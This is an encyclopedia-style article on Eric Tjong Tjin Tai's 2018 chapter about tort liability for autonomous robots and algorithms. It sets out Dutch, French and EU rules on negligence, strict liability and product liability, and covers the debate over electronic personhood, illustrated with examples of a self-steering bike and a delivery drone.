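# Eric Tjong Tjin Tai's chapter on liability for (semi-)autonomous systems, robots and algorithms

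## The 2018 chapter, its author and the basic rules of tort law

*Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems* (2018) is a book chapter by the Dutch legal scholar Eric Tjong Tjin Tai about who must pay when a robot or an algorithm causes harm. It deals with tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate another for harm outside a contract. Lawyers in civil-law countries such as France and the Netherlands also call this field delict or extra-contractual liability. A (semi-)autonomous system is a robot or program that operates without a person directing each step, such as a self-driving car or a program that sets prices.

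*Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems* is chapter 4 (pages 55–82) of the *Research Handbook in Data Science and Law*, a 512-page collection that Edward Elgar published on 28 December 2018. Tilburg University's record lists the chapter as peer-reviewed and gives its abstract as "comparative overview", which in legal scholarship means a study that compares the rules of several countries.

The chapter is behind the publisher's paywall, but Tjong Tjin Tai had already published and lectured on the subject in Dutch. With S. Boesten he published *Aansprakelijkheid, zelfrijdende auto’s en andere zelfbesturende objecten* (2016), on the options open to the victim of an accident with a self-steering object. In May 2017 he gave a lecture called *Aansprakelijkheid voor robots en algoritmes* (2017), "Liability for robots and algorithms", and in June he published a journal article of the same title,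 which analyses Dutch law with comparative notes. These texts show how he reasoned in the two years before the chapter, but the chapter may differ from them, since he may have changed his mind on details by the end of 2018.

According to the biographical note in *Homo Digitalis* (2016), a volume of reports for the Dutch lawyers' association, Tjong Tjin Tai studied computer science in Delft and then philosophy and law in Amsterdam. He spent six years as a systems analyst before he became an advocate, handling Supreme Court appeals and technology and intellectual property cases. His doctoral thesis of 2007 dealt with the ethics of care and with duties of care, the legal concept that matters most to robot liability. He joined Tilburg University that year and has been professor of private law there since 2010.

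Tjong Tjin Tai also edited the *Research Handbook in Data Science and Law* with Vanessa Mak and Anna Berlee. The publisher presents it as the first volume to map the legal implications of data science. The first part considers how far current rules reach in areas of law from contract to taxation, and whether legislators need to add to them. The liability chapter is in this part, between a chapter on liability for lost data and one on consumer contracts for internet-connected devices. The second part treats data science as a tool for lawyers.

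In *Introduction to the research handbook in data science and law (second edition)*, Mak, Tjong Tjin Tai and Berlee (2024) described the first edition's question as whether data-driven technologies require regulation. They added that such technologies often fit badly into existing legal categories, and gave software as an example. When shops sold programs on floppy disks, whoever owned the disk owned the copy. Now that buyers download programs, there is no disk, and lawyers have to decide whether anyone can own a copy at all. Tort law has a similar problem, because who pays may depend on whether a program counts as a thing, a product or neither.

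### Three routes to compensation

An ordinary accident shows how the existing rules work. A baker is riding a cargo bike down a slope when the brake cable snaps, and the bike hits a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's wrist. The pedestrian, who has no contract with the baker, loses a month's wages and wants compensation from someone.

**Negligence** is liability for failing to take the care that the law required. Its equivalent in civil-law systems is fault liability, which Dutch law sets out in article 6:162 of the Civil Code. People are liable for their own failure to take care, so here the claim is against the baker. The pedestrian must prove that the baker had a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others), that the baker breached it, and that the breach led to the injury. The outcome here depends mostly on maintenance. If a mechanic had warned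 the baker about a fraying cable, the pedestrian will probably win. If the mechanic had serviced the bike the week before and found nothing wrong, the claim will probably fail, and the pedestrian will bear the loss despite being blameless. Besides showing that they took reasonable care, defendants can dispute the causal link or argue that the victim was also careless, which usually reduces the award.

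**Strict liability** follows from a person's relation to the source of the harm, for instance as the possessor of a thing or the parent of a child, and does not require proof that the person was at fault. Legislators and courts have created it for particular dangers, and the list differs a good deal from country to country. The Dutch rule that fits the bike is article 6:173, which Tjong Tjin Tai quoted in his lecture. It concerns movable things that are known to be especially dangerous when they fall below the standard one may set for them. If such a thing falls below that standard and the danger comes about, its possessor is liable. The pedestrian must therefore prove that the bike was defective and that the defect led to the injury, but how carefully the baker looked after the bike is irrelevant.

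The baker still has one defence. The possessor escapes liability if, under the ordinary test of fault, they would not have been at fault even had they known of the danger at the moment it arose. If a passing lorry throws up a stone that cuts a cable in good condition two metres before the crossing, the defence succeeds, because a rider who knew at once could still have done nothing. If the cable had been fraying unseen for a month, the defence fails, because a baker who knew about it would have replaced it.

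**Product liability** is a producer's liability for harm that a defect in its product causes. In 2018 it was based on Directive 85/374 of 1985 throughout the European Union. The defendant is now the manufacturer of the bike or the cable. The pedestrian must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Tjong Tjin Tai listed production defects, information defects and design defects in his lecture. A broken strand in a single cable would be a production defect, a manual that doesn't say when to replace the cable would have an information defect, and a cable too thin for a loaded cargo bike would have a design defect.

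The manufacturer has more defences than the baker. It can show that the defect was probably absent when the bike went on the market, which is a good defence if the cable simply wore out. It can also invoke the development-risk defence in article 6:185 of the Dutch code, under which a producer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. This defence is almost no help with a brake cable, since engineers have long known how steel cable fails, but it may help the maker of a new kind of machine a great deal. It allows an argument about what the producer could have known, which is close to an argument about fault, even though product liability is formally strict.

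### What changes when nobody is steering

Suppose software steers the bike instead, and the baker is standing at the oven when it hits the pedestrian. Nobody chose to drive at the pedestrian, or chose the speed or the route. Negligence depends on a person's conduct, and the only human conduct here came earlier, when somebody bought the machine, somebody trained the software, and somebody decided that it was ready for that street. In his lecture, Tjong Tjin Tai listed the autonomy of algorithms among the objections to liability, explaining that there is no intention and no conduct of one's own.

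The behaviour may also be hard to foresee. The World Economic Forum noted in *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017) that a manufacturer has more trouble foreseeing problems when robots learn and adapt in unpredictable ways. This weakens the claim in negligence, because a careful person takes precautions against foreseeable harm. It can also weaken the claim against the producer, who may reply that nobody could have discovered the harmful behaviour before release, or that it arose only afterwards, from what the machine learned on the road. But courts generally consider whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, and seldom whether anyone could have predicted its exact course. For example, it is foreseeable that a self-steering bike may hit a pedestrian, even if nobody can predict which way it will swerve.

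Proving the cause of the harm is also difficult. An expert can examine a snapped brake cable and explain why it broke. When a self-steering bike fails to stop, the cause may lie in the code, the training data, a dirty sensor or a recent update, and the pedestrian has access to none of these. Strict liability does not remove this difficulty, because all three routes require the victim to prove what caused the harm. Semi-autonomous systems make it worse, because a human and a program share control and each party can attribute the harm to the part it did not control.

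Later writers have described the strain similarly. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue that AI challenges the existing liability framework because it is autonomous and unpredictable. The engineer McDermid, the lawyer Morgan and the philosopher Porter distinguish a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding a human morally responsible are missing, from a liability gap in the law. The distinction is useful because a legislator can close the legal gap and leave the moral one open. For example, a rule that makes the baker pay for whatever the bike does would compensate the pedestrian even if nobody believed the baker did wrong.

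Tjong Tjin Tai first addressed the need for new law in his own report for *Homo Digitalis*, in a short passage he called only a sketch. He wrote that the open norms of contract and tort would generally be an adequate basis for liability for digital assets. Open norms are broadly worded standards, such as the duty to behave with due care, that courts work out case by case. For digital assets that can act, such as bots, he thought lawyers might reason by analogy from product liability or from the possessor's liability for things or animals. The exception he saw was that the Dutch code confined product liability to movable things, so applying it to data and software would require a change in the statute. A victim of the self-steering bike could sue its manufacturer, because a bike is a movable thing, but someone who suffered the same loss through a standalone program would have a much harder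 case.

### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

While Tjong Tjin Tai was working on these questions, politicians had also taken them up. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation. According to the Parliament's summary, members wanted a directive on civil law rules for robots. Their ideas included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered. EU Reporter explained in *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused.

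The suggestion that drew the most attention was the Parliament's request that the Commission consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run. In the wording that Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted at the time, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The World Economic Forum reported the reasoning that robots had become more than simple tools, that ordinary contract and tort rules were insufficient for them, and that a new category would suit them better than the existing categories of natural person, company, animal or object. The Forum's account of the existing law was too narrow, because it described the 1985 directive as covering only foreseeable damage from manufacturing defects, whereas a defect in design or in the instructions could also make a producer liable.

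In the debate the day before the vote, Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member responsible for the report, told members that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such (Kalogeraki, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, 2017). The proposal was closer to company law than to human rights. A company can owe damages because the law treats it as a person with its own assets. But a robot owns nothing unless somebody gives it assets, so an electronic person could pay a victim only with money put up by its maker, its owner or an insurer, and insurance would matter far more to the pedestrian with the broken wrist than the robot's legal status.

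In April 2018 a group of artificial intelligence and robotics experts objected to electronic personhood in an open letter. That August *Robot Liability* (2018), a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, criticised another part of the resolution, its apparent reliance on strict or semi-strict liability for the robot's user. Users were already liable under national tort law for any fault in operating the device, and the post considered this incentive enough. It also opposed making every manufacturer whose algorithm was less than optimal pay the full cost of accidents, doubting that fair competition would survive.

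Tjong Tjin Tai's closest remark on the subject predates the resolution. In a footnote about bots that open online accounts by themselves, in his report for *Homo Digitalis*, he wrote that such a bot is the responsibility of a legal subject, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and duties. He was describing the law in 2016 and did not say there what he thought of creating a new kind of legal subject.

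## Autonomous systems and a person's own duty of care, 2017–2018

Tjong Tjin Tai wrote in 2016 that some human being or organisation is always responsible for a bot. Even if that is true, the law still has to decide what that person or organisation must have done wrong before they owe damages. The answer depends partly on the system. The title and subtitle of *Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems: Robots and algorithms* distinguish systems that run by themselves from those that share the work with a person, and robots, which have a body, from algorithms, which do not.

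In his lecture of 12 May 2017, Tjong Tjin Tai moved from the humanlike robots of the television series *Westworld* to modern robots and then to algorithms, grouping them all as "autonomous entities". An algorithm's lack of a body matters less than it seems. In his report for *Homo Digitalis* he had discussed the *Beeldbrigade* judgment of 2012, in which the Dutch Supreme Court applied the rules on sale to standard software that a customer buys for a fixed price and may use indefinitely. The court declined to say what kind of object software is, but reasoned that the buyer gets something individualised and can exercise actual control over it. Tjong Tjin Tai pointed out that lawyers describe physical things in much the same way. A duty of care depends on this control. A shop that runs a pricing program can test it, limit it and switch it off, just as the baker can with a self-steering bike.

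Partial autonomy makes more difference to what the law can require of a person. Van Wees (2018), in *Voertuigautomatisering en productaansprakelijkheid*, describes the scale that the engineering organisation SAE International uses for car automation. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and the system continuously. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car can stop safely by itself if the driver does not respond, and a level 5 car can complete the whole journey without a human driver. The most advanced cars on sale in 2018, including Teslas with Autopilot, were at level 2.

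A level 2 driver who reads a book is therefore careless, while a level 3 driver who does the same may be using the car as its maker intended. But a level 3 driver must still take over when the car hands back control, and van Wees cites English research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 in 26. People are bad at staying alert when they have little to do, and van Wees questions whether anyone can design a level 3 car responsibly. If nobody can, it would be unfair to blame the driver for reacting late, and the careless party would be whoever designed a handover that people cannot manage.

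In *Aansprakelijkheid, zelfrijdende auto's en andere zelfbesturende objecten*, Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten argued that the possessor's strict liability for dangerous movable things could cover accidents with self-driving cars. In the lecture a year later, Tjong Tjin Tai began with liability for a person's own fault.

### An algorithm between the person and the harm

The lecture is based on a simple diagram in which an arrow runs from a human actor to an effect, as when the baker rides into a pedestrian. In the next version, an algorithm is placed between the actor and the effect. Tjong Tjin Tai then showed two ways to connect the person to the harm again. The first is the person's own duty of care, which concerns what the person did or failed to do. The second is strict liability, which requires only the person's relation to the object and the object's undesirable "behaviour". He presented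 most of this in keywords and diagrams, without worked examples.

The duty-of-care approach uses article 6:162, which clearly covers a person's own acts. Tjong Tjin Tai asked whether it also covers omissions. He quoted article 1402 of the old Civil Code, which already made people responsible for harm they caused by negligence or carelessness as well as by acts. He then listed three forms a failure of care can take.

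In the simplest case, the carelessness is part of an act, as when the baker sends the bike out in thick fog although the manual says that its cameras need clear weather. A person may also have a duty to look after an object, which, in Tjong Tjin Tai's phrase, "switches on" care. A baker who ignores a month of error messages may have done nothing on the day of the accident but is still liable for that inaction, because looking after the bike is the baker's job. The last case is a pure failure to act by someone who has no connection with the danger, such as a neighbour who sees the bike swerving down the street and does nothing.

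The neighbour will almost never have to pay. Tjong Tjin Tai quoted the Supreme Court's skipping-rope judgment of 22 November 1974, in which a bread deliverer had tripped over a rope. The court held that people who notice a danger they are not responsible for generally have a legal duty to remove it or warn others only if they actually realised how serious it was, and not merely because a sensible person would have. The court made an exception for special duties of care, which can follow from a relationship with the victim or with the place.

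This rule protects an engineer who spots a bug in a rival's published code and gives it no further thought, but not the rival, who created the danger, or the baker, who has charge of the bike. A manufacturer that stops issuing updates might also call that a pure failure to act, but the argument is weak because the manufacturer put the machine on the street.

### From the cellar hatch to the perfect driver

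On how much care people must take with dangers they create, Tjong Tjin Tai referred to *Kelderluik*, the Supreme Court's 1965 judgment about a cellar hatch. A man delivering Coca-Cola to an Amsterdam café left the hatch open, and a customer on the way to the toilet fell in. The court considered how likely it was that people would not look where they were going, how likely an accident then was, how serious the injuries could be, and how much trouble it would have been to take precautions.

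A manufacturer that leaves a speed limit out of a cargo bike's software has probably been careless, because many pedestrians look at their phones, a loaded bike can break bones, and the limit costs almost nothing. Having somebody walk beside every bike would prevent more accidents, but then there would be little point in having the machine. The test works fairly well for systems that learn because it uses general likelihoods. But it requires some idea of how often things go wrong, and often only the manufacturer has the figures.

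The standard of care is much stricter in traffic. Under the heading liability "in extremis", Tjong Tjin Tai cited the *Meppelse Ree* case of 11 November 1983, in which a driver, Vos, swerved to avoid a roe deer and caused a collision. The Supreme Court accepted that Vos's reaction to the sudden emergency was humanly understandable, but refused to find his driving entirely free of legal blame. Tjong Tjin Tai described the resulting duty as that of the "perfect driver" and measured it against all possible accidents. A perfect driver prevents nearly every accident that anyone could prevent, so a fault rule comes close to strict liability without any change in the statute.

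He listed the case next to article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, under which the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle is liable to pedestrians and cyclists unless force majeure caused the accident. Van Wees thinks that an owner very probably cannot plead force majeure when an automated driving system malfunctions. Motorists who are hit have less protection, and van Wees finds it unclear how far a driver is liable to them under article 6:162 for a defect that was not the driver's fault.

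The perfect driver is an awkward model for somebody who is not driving. Vos had his hands on the wheel, but with a self-steering bike the standard can only apply to what people did beforehand. A perfect developer is also much harder to describe than a perfect driver. It is fairly clear what a driver should do when a deer appears, but less clear how many encounters with deer a developer should have tested.

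### What a careful person does with an autonomous system

Tjong Tjin Tai gave six precautions that could fill in the duty of care. The first is training, since a bike trained only on dry, flat streets is not ready for a snowy hill. Learning from tests means changing the system after a failure as well as recording it. Thinking through scenarios covers what the tests have missed, including what other people may do to the system. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig's 2020 article in an American law review, opens with the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft shut down in March 2016 after it began posting racist and misogynistic messages. Tay was supposed to learn from Twitter, and a developer who had considered hostile users might have foreseen this.

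The other three precautions concern the machine in operation. Radar and infrared can detect a pedestrian when glare or darkness prevents a camera from doing so. Limits may be internal, such as a maximum speed in the software, or external, such as a fenced route, although Tjong Tjin Tai put a question mark after this pair. A kill switch lets a person stop the system, but only helps if somebody is watching and has time to press it. The number of these precautions the law requires will depend on the danger. A pricing program does not need radar, but a cap on how far it can raise a price in one day is easy to add and may prevent a good deal of harm.

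Rachum-Twaig doubts that courts can set the right level of care in this way, because the technical baseline keeps changing and the harms are hard to foresee. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* instead proposes fixing some duties in advance, such as monitoring the robot, building in an emergency brake, and providing support and patches after the sale. A party that fails to meet these duties is liable. If the party meets them, the victim has to prove negligence in the usual way and loses some other claims, including product liability.

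The emergency brake is much the same as the kill switch, but otherwise the two lists differ in timing. Most of what Tjong Tjin Tai named happens before release, while Rachum-Twaig puts more weight on what happens afterwards. That emphasis fills a gap for systems that keep learning. But the immunity from product liability seems a large concession, because a manufacturer with an excellent patching service could escape strict liability for a badly designed machine.

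### Two objections and three answers

Tjong Tjin Tai raised two objections to holding people liable for what algorithms do. One is that algorithms act autonomously, so a person may have neither intended the harmful act nor carried it out. The lack of intention matters little in negligence, which does not require intent to harm. The objection that the person did not act is more serious. Suppose a newspaper's program writes and publishes an article that wrongly calls a shopkeeper a thief. If a journalist had published the same accusation without checking it, the shopkeeper would have a good claim. But everyone at the newspaper may have been careful with the program.

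His reply, again phrased as a question, was to treat the result as if a person had acted and ask whether that act would have been wrongful. Dutch law already makes a similar comparison for young children. *Extra-Contractual Liability for Wrongs Committed by Autonomous Systems* (2020), a chapter in the collection *Algorithms and Law*, goes further and considers what standard of care people can reasonably expect of the system itself. It proposes that the keeper and the operator should be strictly liable for any wrong the system commits. Tjong Tjin Tai, by contrast, listed the comparison as one way to determine what a person's own duty of care requires.

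Human conduct is an imperfect standard for judging a machine. A bike with infrared sensors can detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no rider would have seen, so the human standard is too low for it. The same bike may fail to recognise a child in a carnival costume. Hardly any rider would make that mistake, and the bike's developer may have struggled to foresee it.

The other objection comes from internet law. Dutch and European rules shield certain intermediaries from liability for information that other people supply, and Tjong Tjin Tai asked whether internet providers, and perhaps platforms, therefore escape liability for automatic search results. If they do, other firms may argue that automation should excuse them too. That argument should fail, because an intermediary passes on other people's information, which a self-steering bike does not do, and because a general excuse would reward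 firms for taking people out of their decisions. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had a related worry about giving robots legal personality. It warned in May 2017 that liability could lose its preventive effect once the maker no longer bore the risk (Hijink 2019, *Robots in de boardroom*).

Neither reply helps a victim who cannot get access to the code or the test results. Tjong Tjin Tai suggested addressing this by adjusting the duty of care and using presumptions of proof. For example, once the pedestrian shows that the bike rode onto the pavement, a court could presume carelessness, and the manufacturer would have to produce its training records, test results and logs to rebut this. This is probably the most useful of his answers, because the burden falls on the side that has the evidence, and a careful manufacturer can still win. Rachum-Twaig also presumes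 negligence, but from a missing precaution, which the victim may find harder to discover than the accident itself.

His third answer was the EU law principle of effectiveness, which says that national rules must not make it practically impossible for people to use the rights that EU law gives them. Tjong Tjin Tai mentioned the right to be forgotten and competition law. In 2014 the European Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove links from the results for a person's name, even though software compiles those results automatically. The right would be worth little if the person first had to find a careless employee. Likewise, if two shops' pricing programs arrive at the same high price, customers pay too much whether or not any person agreed to it.

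Tjong Tjin Tai presented this as an alternative to the duty of care, and at the end of the lecture was still asking whether the law was placing a new emphasis on effectiveness. The argument is strongest where legislation gives someone a specific right, such as the right to have a link removed. The pedestrian with the broken wrist mostly wants damages under general tort law, where an appeal to effectiveness is hard to distinguish from an argument for strict liability.

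Tjong Tjin Tai remained broadly optimistic about the existing law. In his June 2017 journal article, which Hijink quotes, he concluded that the Dutch Civil Code contains the elements of an acceptable regime for robots and algorithms. He credited its relatively open standard of care and its lack of limits on the kinds of damage a victim can recover. Hijink, writing about robots as company directors, also considered liability a technical legal problem that could be solved. He suggested as one model the European rule that a company may sit on a board only if it appoints a human as its permanent representative.

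Unlike Dutch law, the law in other countries may limit the kinds of damage covered. Rachum-Twaig notes that product liability and other tort doctrines commonly cover only physical injury and property damage. They may therefore exclude invasions of privacy and pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. An investor who loses savings through a carelessly tested trading program could have a claim under the Dutch standard of care, but not in a country with those limits.

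## Strict liability for children, animals, objects and products, 2017–2018

Tjong Tjin Tai's second approach was strict liability, based on a person's relation to the robot. In his May 2017 lecture, he started from article 1403 of the old Dutch Civil Code, which made people responsible for the acts of persons they answered for and for harm from things under their supervision. He then went through the current rules on children, animals and movable things, looking for one that suits an autonomous system. *Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems* also lists strict liability as a keyword, but the analysis below comes from the lecture.

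Suppose that a courier company's autonomous drone hits a passer-by while landing and breaks her collarbone, although nobody at the company has made a mistake. This example is not from Tjong Tjin Tai, who mentioned drones only as an example of a robot with a limited task. Custers, in *Aansprakelijkheid voor drones*, distinguishes autonomous drones, which choose their own route to a goal, from automatic drones, which follow a preprogrammed route.

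That last assumption is generous for 2018, when professional operators needed an exemption to fly. They generally had to keep the drone in sight, within 500 metres of the pilot and at least 150 metres from built-up areas and crowds. A company that ignored these rules would probably be liable for its own fault, so the passer-by would not need to rely on strict liability.

### Parents and children

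Under article 6:169 of the Civil Code, whoever has parental authority or guardianship over a child under 14 is liable for the harm the child does to others. The child's conduct must be an act for which the child would be liable if age were no obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that courts must judge the act as if an adult had done it. So if a six-year-old throws a stone through a window, the parents pay, although nobody expects a six-year-old to be as careful as an adult.

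The rule exists because parents look after their children and can prevent harm by supervising them. Tjong Tjin Tai compared it with German law, which is also based on a duty to supervise. But German parents can escape liability by showing that they supervised properly, while Dutch parents of a child under 14 cannot.

He presented the rule as making parents liable for the gap between the care that an average child takes and the care that the law requires of an adult. Robots can leave a similar gap. A drone may fly as well as any other drone of its type and still be clumsier than a careful human courier. If it dropped a parcel crate on somebody's shoulder, the courier company would be liable on this model, because a person who did the same would be at fault.

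The analogy is weaker on who the parent is. In most families the same people raise and supervise the child, but here the manufacturer trained the drone and the courier company supervises it. The rule also covers only acts, so it would not help the owner of a warehouse that burns down because a security drone failed to report a fire.

### Animals and their own energy

Article 6:179 makes the possessor of an animal liable for the harm it does, unless the possessor would have escaped liability even with full control over the animal's behaviour. If a dog bites a postman, the possessor is liable, because making a dog bite a postman would be wrongful. If the dog bites a burglar who is attacking the possessor, the claim may fail, because people may defend themselves.

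The old code already made owners and users of animals liable, even for an animal that had strayed or escaped, but Tjong Tjin Tai described that rule as a presumption of fault. In judgments of 1984 (about a sow known as Yellow 113) and 2016, the Supreme Court instead based the liability on the unpredictable forces that come from an animal's own energy as a living being. As with children, Tjong Tjin Tai saw a gap between the "care" of an ordinary trained animal and the duty of a human.

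This reason suits a learning robot better than parental supervision does, because the robot may also do things its possessor neither wanted nor expected. The courier company would again be liable, since a person in full control of the drone would have had no excuse for landing it on a pedestrian. The company might avoid liability if the drone had swerved to avoid a child and a human pilot could properly have done the same.

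The law has good reason to hold a dog's possessor liable for a bite, because hardly anyone else could have prevented it. But a drone, unlike a dog, runs on software, and its manufacturer can change how every one of its drones lands. In slides for the German Ethics Council, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner rejected the analogy between robots and animals for German law, where the rule on animal keepers covers only animals (Wagner (2019)). He also raised the possibility of treating a robot as a "digital" assistant, by analogy with the rule on people who carry out tasks for someone else. Otherwise, users are liable for breaching their own duties, such as the duty to test a robot extensively before putting it to work and to monitor it afterwards.

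### What one may demand of a robot

A drone is a movable thing, so article 6:173, the rule that applied to the baker's bike, covers it directly. A dangerous thing can still meet the standard that one may set for it, as a pistol with a working safety catch does, so danger alone does not make the possessor liable. If the courier company leases the drone, it is still liable, because the code places this liability on a business that uses the thing.

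The claim depends on what that standard is for a robot, and Tjong Tjin Tai considered two possibilities. One is that a robot should do a limited task well. For the drone, this means delivering the parcel undamaged to the right address, and a drone that cannot recognise people might meet this standard if its maker never promised that it could. The other is that a robot replaces a human and should avoid harming third parties, as the human would. Here he referred to Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose robots may not injure human beings. He also wondered whether some things have an equivalent of an animal's own energy, which would call for supervision and precautions.

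The broader standard is fairer to the passer-by because the courier company knew what the drone could do and chose to use it, while she had no say in what it could do or whether it was used.

Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten had already proposed a human standard for self-driving cars in *Aansprakelijkheid, zelfrijdende auto’s en andere zelfbesturende objecten*. The Utrecht scholar Engelhard (2017) reports their view in *Wetgever, pas op! De (vrijwel) autonome auto komt eraan*: a self-driving car is defective if it does not drive as one may expect of a standard human driver, as far as the state of the art allows. She finds this standard suitable for simple errors, such as steering wrongly on a rush-hour lane. It works less well for a maker like Tesla, which advertised its self-driving technology as twice as safe as the average human driver and should arguably meet a higher standard. But Tesla also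 called its Autopilot system a beta version, and Engelhard doubts that buyers of such a new technology can reasonably expect perfection.

Wagner rejected the human standard in his 2018 post on the Oxford Law Blogs because algorithms and people cause different accidents. If a court compared the algorithm with other algorithms instead, only the best one on the market would meet the standard. A minimum level of performance would avoid that result. For example, a court could require every delivery drone to detect a standing adult in daylight, without requiring it to detect a cat at night as the best model can.

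### State-of-the-art care or the French keeper

Tjong Tjin Tai then set out two readings of the standard in article 6:173. One, the state-of-the-art reading, requires the utmost care in preventing defects. The passer-by would have to show that better sensors, software or tests were available and that the drone fell short without them. This would take an expert and probably the manufacturer's records.

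The keeper reading comes from Article 1384 of the French Civil Code (in the old numbering, which Tjong Tjin Tai used), which makes people responsible for the things in their keeping. The keeper, or *gardien*, is normally the person who uses and controls the thing, and the liability is again based on supervision. In Tjong Tjin Tai's summary, the keeper is fully liable for undesirable consequences, as if they had been holding the thing in their hand, provided that the thing was active and abnormal.

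If somebody trips over a drone that is switched off in its rack, the drone is not active. If somebody runs under a drone while it is descending slowly onto a marked landing pad, the drone is active but may be behaving normally. If a drone comes down on a pedestrian on the pavement, it is both active and behaving abnormally, and the pedestrian could prove this with a witness or a video, without access to the code.

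The choice between the readings matters most when the drone was as good as current technology allowed. The passer-by then gets full compensation from the company under the keeper reading, but nothing under the state-of-the-art reading. The keeper reading resembles the rules on children and animals, under which the parent or possessor is liable for behaviour that would be wrongful in a human. Its weakness is that article 6:173 makes the possessor liable only for a thing that falls below a standard, so a court would have to accept that one abnormal landing is enough to show this. Tjong Tjin Tai presented both readings, with a question mark, and did not choose between them.

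### Product liability and unknown defects

The passer-by could also claim against the manufacturer for any of the three kinds of defect that Tjong Tjin Tai lists. The courier's drone has a production defect if a factory worker soldered one motor badly, an information defect if the manual does not warn that the cameras work poorly in low sun, and a design defect if the landing software never checks for people. Design defects are likely to matter most for robots because one mistake in the algorithm can injure people wherever the drones fly. As Wagner points out, the whole fleet runs the same algorithm.

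Wagner also doubts that this liability is really strict. To decide whether a product is defective, courts weigh the cost of precautions against the likelihood and size of the harm, which is much the same as the test for negligence.

Shortly after asking what one may demand of a robot, Tjong Tjin Tai quoted the development-risk defence under the heading "State of the art?". This defence protects producers against claims for undiscoverable defects. He seems to have considered basing the standard for possessors on the law on producers.

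Engelhard tests the defence on a Tesla Model S that drove into a white trailer in 2016, although its brakes should have come on seven seconds before the crash. Nobody had known that the sensors could not pick out a white trailer against a bright horizon. If that blind spot is the defect, Tesla has a respectable defence. But Engelhard suggests that the defect may have been selling a car that allowed hands-free driving, which everyone knew was dangerous and Tesla warned against. The outcome may therefore depend on how broadly the victim's lawyer describes the defect. For the drone, a narrow description would be that the camera confused a grey coat with wet asphalt, which may have been impossible to discover. A broader one would be that the drone lands without making sure that the ground is clear, which could have been discovered.

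Engelhard explains that, under the second paragraph of article 6:173, the possessor is in principle not liable for a defect that falls under product liability. The possessor remains liable, however, if the defect did not exist when the manufacturer put the product on the market, or for property damage too small for a product liability claim (the threshold was €500). In Custers's account, the pilot or possessor may instead pay first and then claim from the producer if the hardware or software was at fault. But if the defect was there from the start, the second paragraph usually lets the victim claim only from the producer.

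The result for the passer-by depends on why the drone hit her:

| Cause | By analogy with children or animals | Possessor's liability (6:173) | Product liability | French keeper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A propeller wore out in use | Unclear, because a breakage is hardly "behaviour" | Courier company pays | No claim | Courier company pays |
| The original software had a flaw that tests could have revealed | Courier company pays | Company pays only for minor property damage | Manufacturer pays | Courier company pays |
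| The original software had a flaw that nobody could have discovered | Courier company pays | Company pays only for minor property damage | Manufacturer escapes | Courier company pays |

The Dutch rules produce an odd result when a flaw is undiscoverable. On the wording of article 6:173, the company is not liable for the broken collarbone because the flaw is a product defect. The manufacturer is not liable either, because nobody could have found the flaw. Yet the company might still have to replace a pair of glasses worth €200. Engelhard reaches the same conclusion about self-driving cars generally, warning that victims will bear the cost of risks nobody yet knows about.

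A drone that keeps learning after the sale makes the division harder to apply. The manufacturer may argue that the harmful behaviour arose only in use, which would make the company liable. The company may reply that the learning method was defective from the start because it allowed such behaviour. Engelhard notes that if a manufacturer makes it plausible that a software defect arose later, victims will find this hard to rebut because they lack the technical knowledge.

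### Algorithms without a body

In 2018 an algorithm inside a drone was fairly easy to classify, because the drone is a movable thing and a product, and bad software can make it defective. A standalone program was not an object under article 6:173, because the Dutch code defines things as tangible. It was unsettled whether such a program was a product. Engelhard wrote in 2017 that most authors thought software should count as a product under the 1985 directive, but that the European Court of Justice had not yet decided. Tjong Tjin Tai had taken the stricter view in 2016 that the Dutch statute would have to change before software could count as a product.

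If the courier company had downloaded the landing program from a separate developer, the passer-by's product liability claim against that developer would be uncertain. She would have a better argument against the company, namely that the drone became defective when the company installed the program. According to Engelhard, a firm that supplied wrong weather or location data would be liable only if it was at fault.

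Tjong Tjin Tai did not think this left a serious gap. In his report for *Homo Digitalis* he had argued that private law should recognise digital objects without requiring them to resemble physical things. In the lecture he concluded that the Civil Code had a specific rule for movable things and enough open norms to deal with "active" intangible objects. He also asked whether an algorithm that objectively falls short in protecting someone's rights could count as active and abnormal, which would extend the French idea to software. Under the open norms, however, liability for harm from a program alone mostly depends on the duty of care, so the victim loses the advantages of strict liability.

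### Wagner's case for the manufacturer

Wagner's main argument concerns prevention. The user's behaviour largely determined whether older products caused accidents, but the manufacturer determines how a whole fleet of autonomous products behaves. The manufacturer is therefore the "cheapest cost avoider", an economic term for the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and it may be the only party that can prevent them. If the courier company had to pay for every bad landing, the manufacturer would have less reason to improve the software. The company could claim the money back from the manufacturer, but Wagner considers a second round of claims wasteful. He thinks fault liability is sufficient for users because it already discourages them from misusing or interfering with the product.

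Wagner's argument depends on manufacturers selling hardware and software as a closed package. If users can combine components themselves or alter the safety features, he sees some use in giving the robot legal personality and compulsory insurance, because victims should be able to claim against the robot without having to find out which component failed. Wagner (2023) still called stricter liability for manufacturers the right answer to digitalisation, and rejected shifting liability to users or operators.

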